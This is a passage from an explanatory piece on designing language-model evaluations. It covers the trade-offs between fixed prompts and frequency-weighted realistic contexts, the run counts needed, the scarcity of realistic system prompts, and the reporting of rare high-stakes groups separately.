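| Main costs | Few; the researcher must publish the exact wording | Many more runs, access to real conversations, and a defensible choice of weights |
| Main weakness | May describe a situation that users rarely encounter | Goes out of date as use changes, and is hard for others to reproduce |
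| Best suited to | Comparing model versions, and experiments on causes | Claims about what users of a particular product will be told |

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by asking each question twice per context. With 100 questions and 50 contexts, this takes 10,000 answers instead of 100,000. It gives a good estimate of the average but a poor one for any single combination of question and context. The number of contexts also limits precision, as the number of questions does, because both are samples.

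Realistic contexts are harder to obtain than additional runs. Companies have records of real conversations, but privacy restricts their use, and invented conversations may not resemble real ones. When the DeepMind researchers asked models how likely various system prompts were to occur in deployment, every model except Gemma rated most of MASK's prompts much less plausible than a set written by real users of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications. Outside researchers can reasonably start with public collections like this, although they contain the developer's instructions and not the long conversations that follow.

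The choice of weights can determine the result. If 1% of a product's conversations are with people in a medical emergency, the model's answers to them will barely affect an average weighted by frequency. A developer deciding whether to release the product should report that group separately, with enough questions and contexts to make the uncertainty interval narrow enough to be useful.
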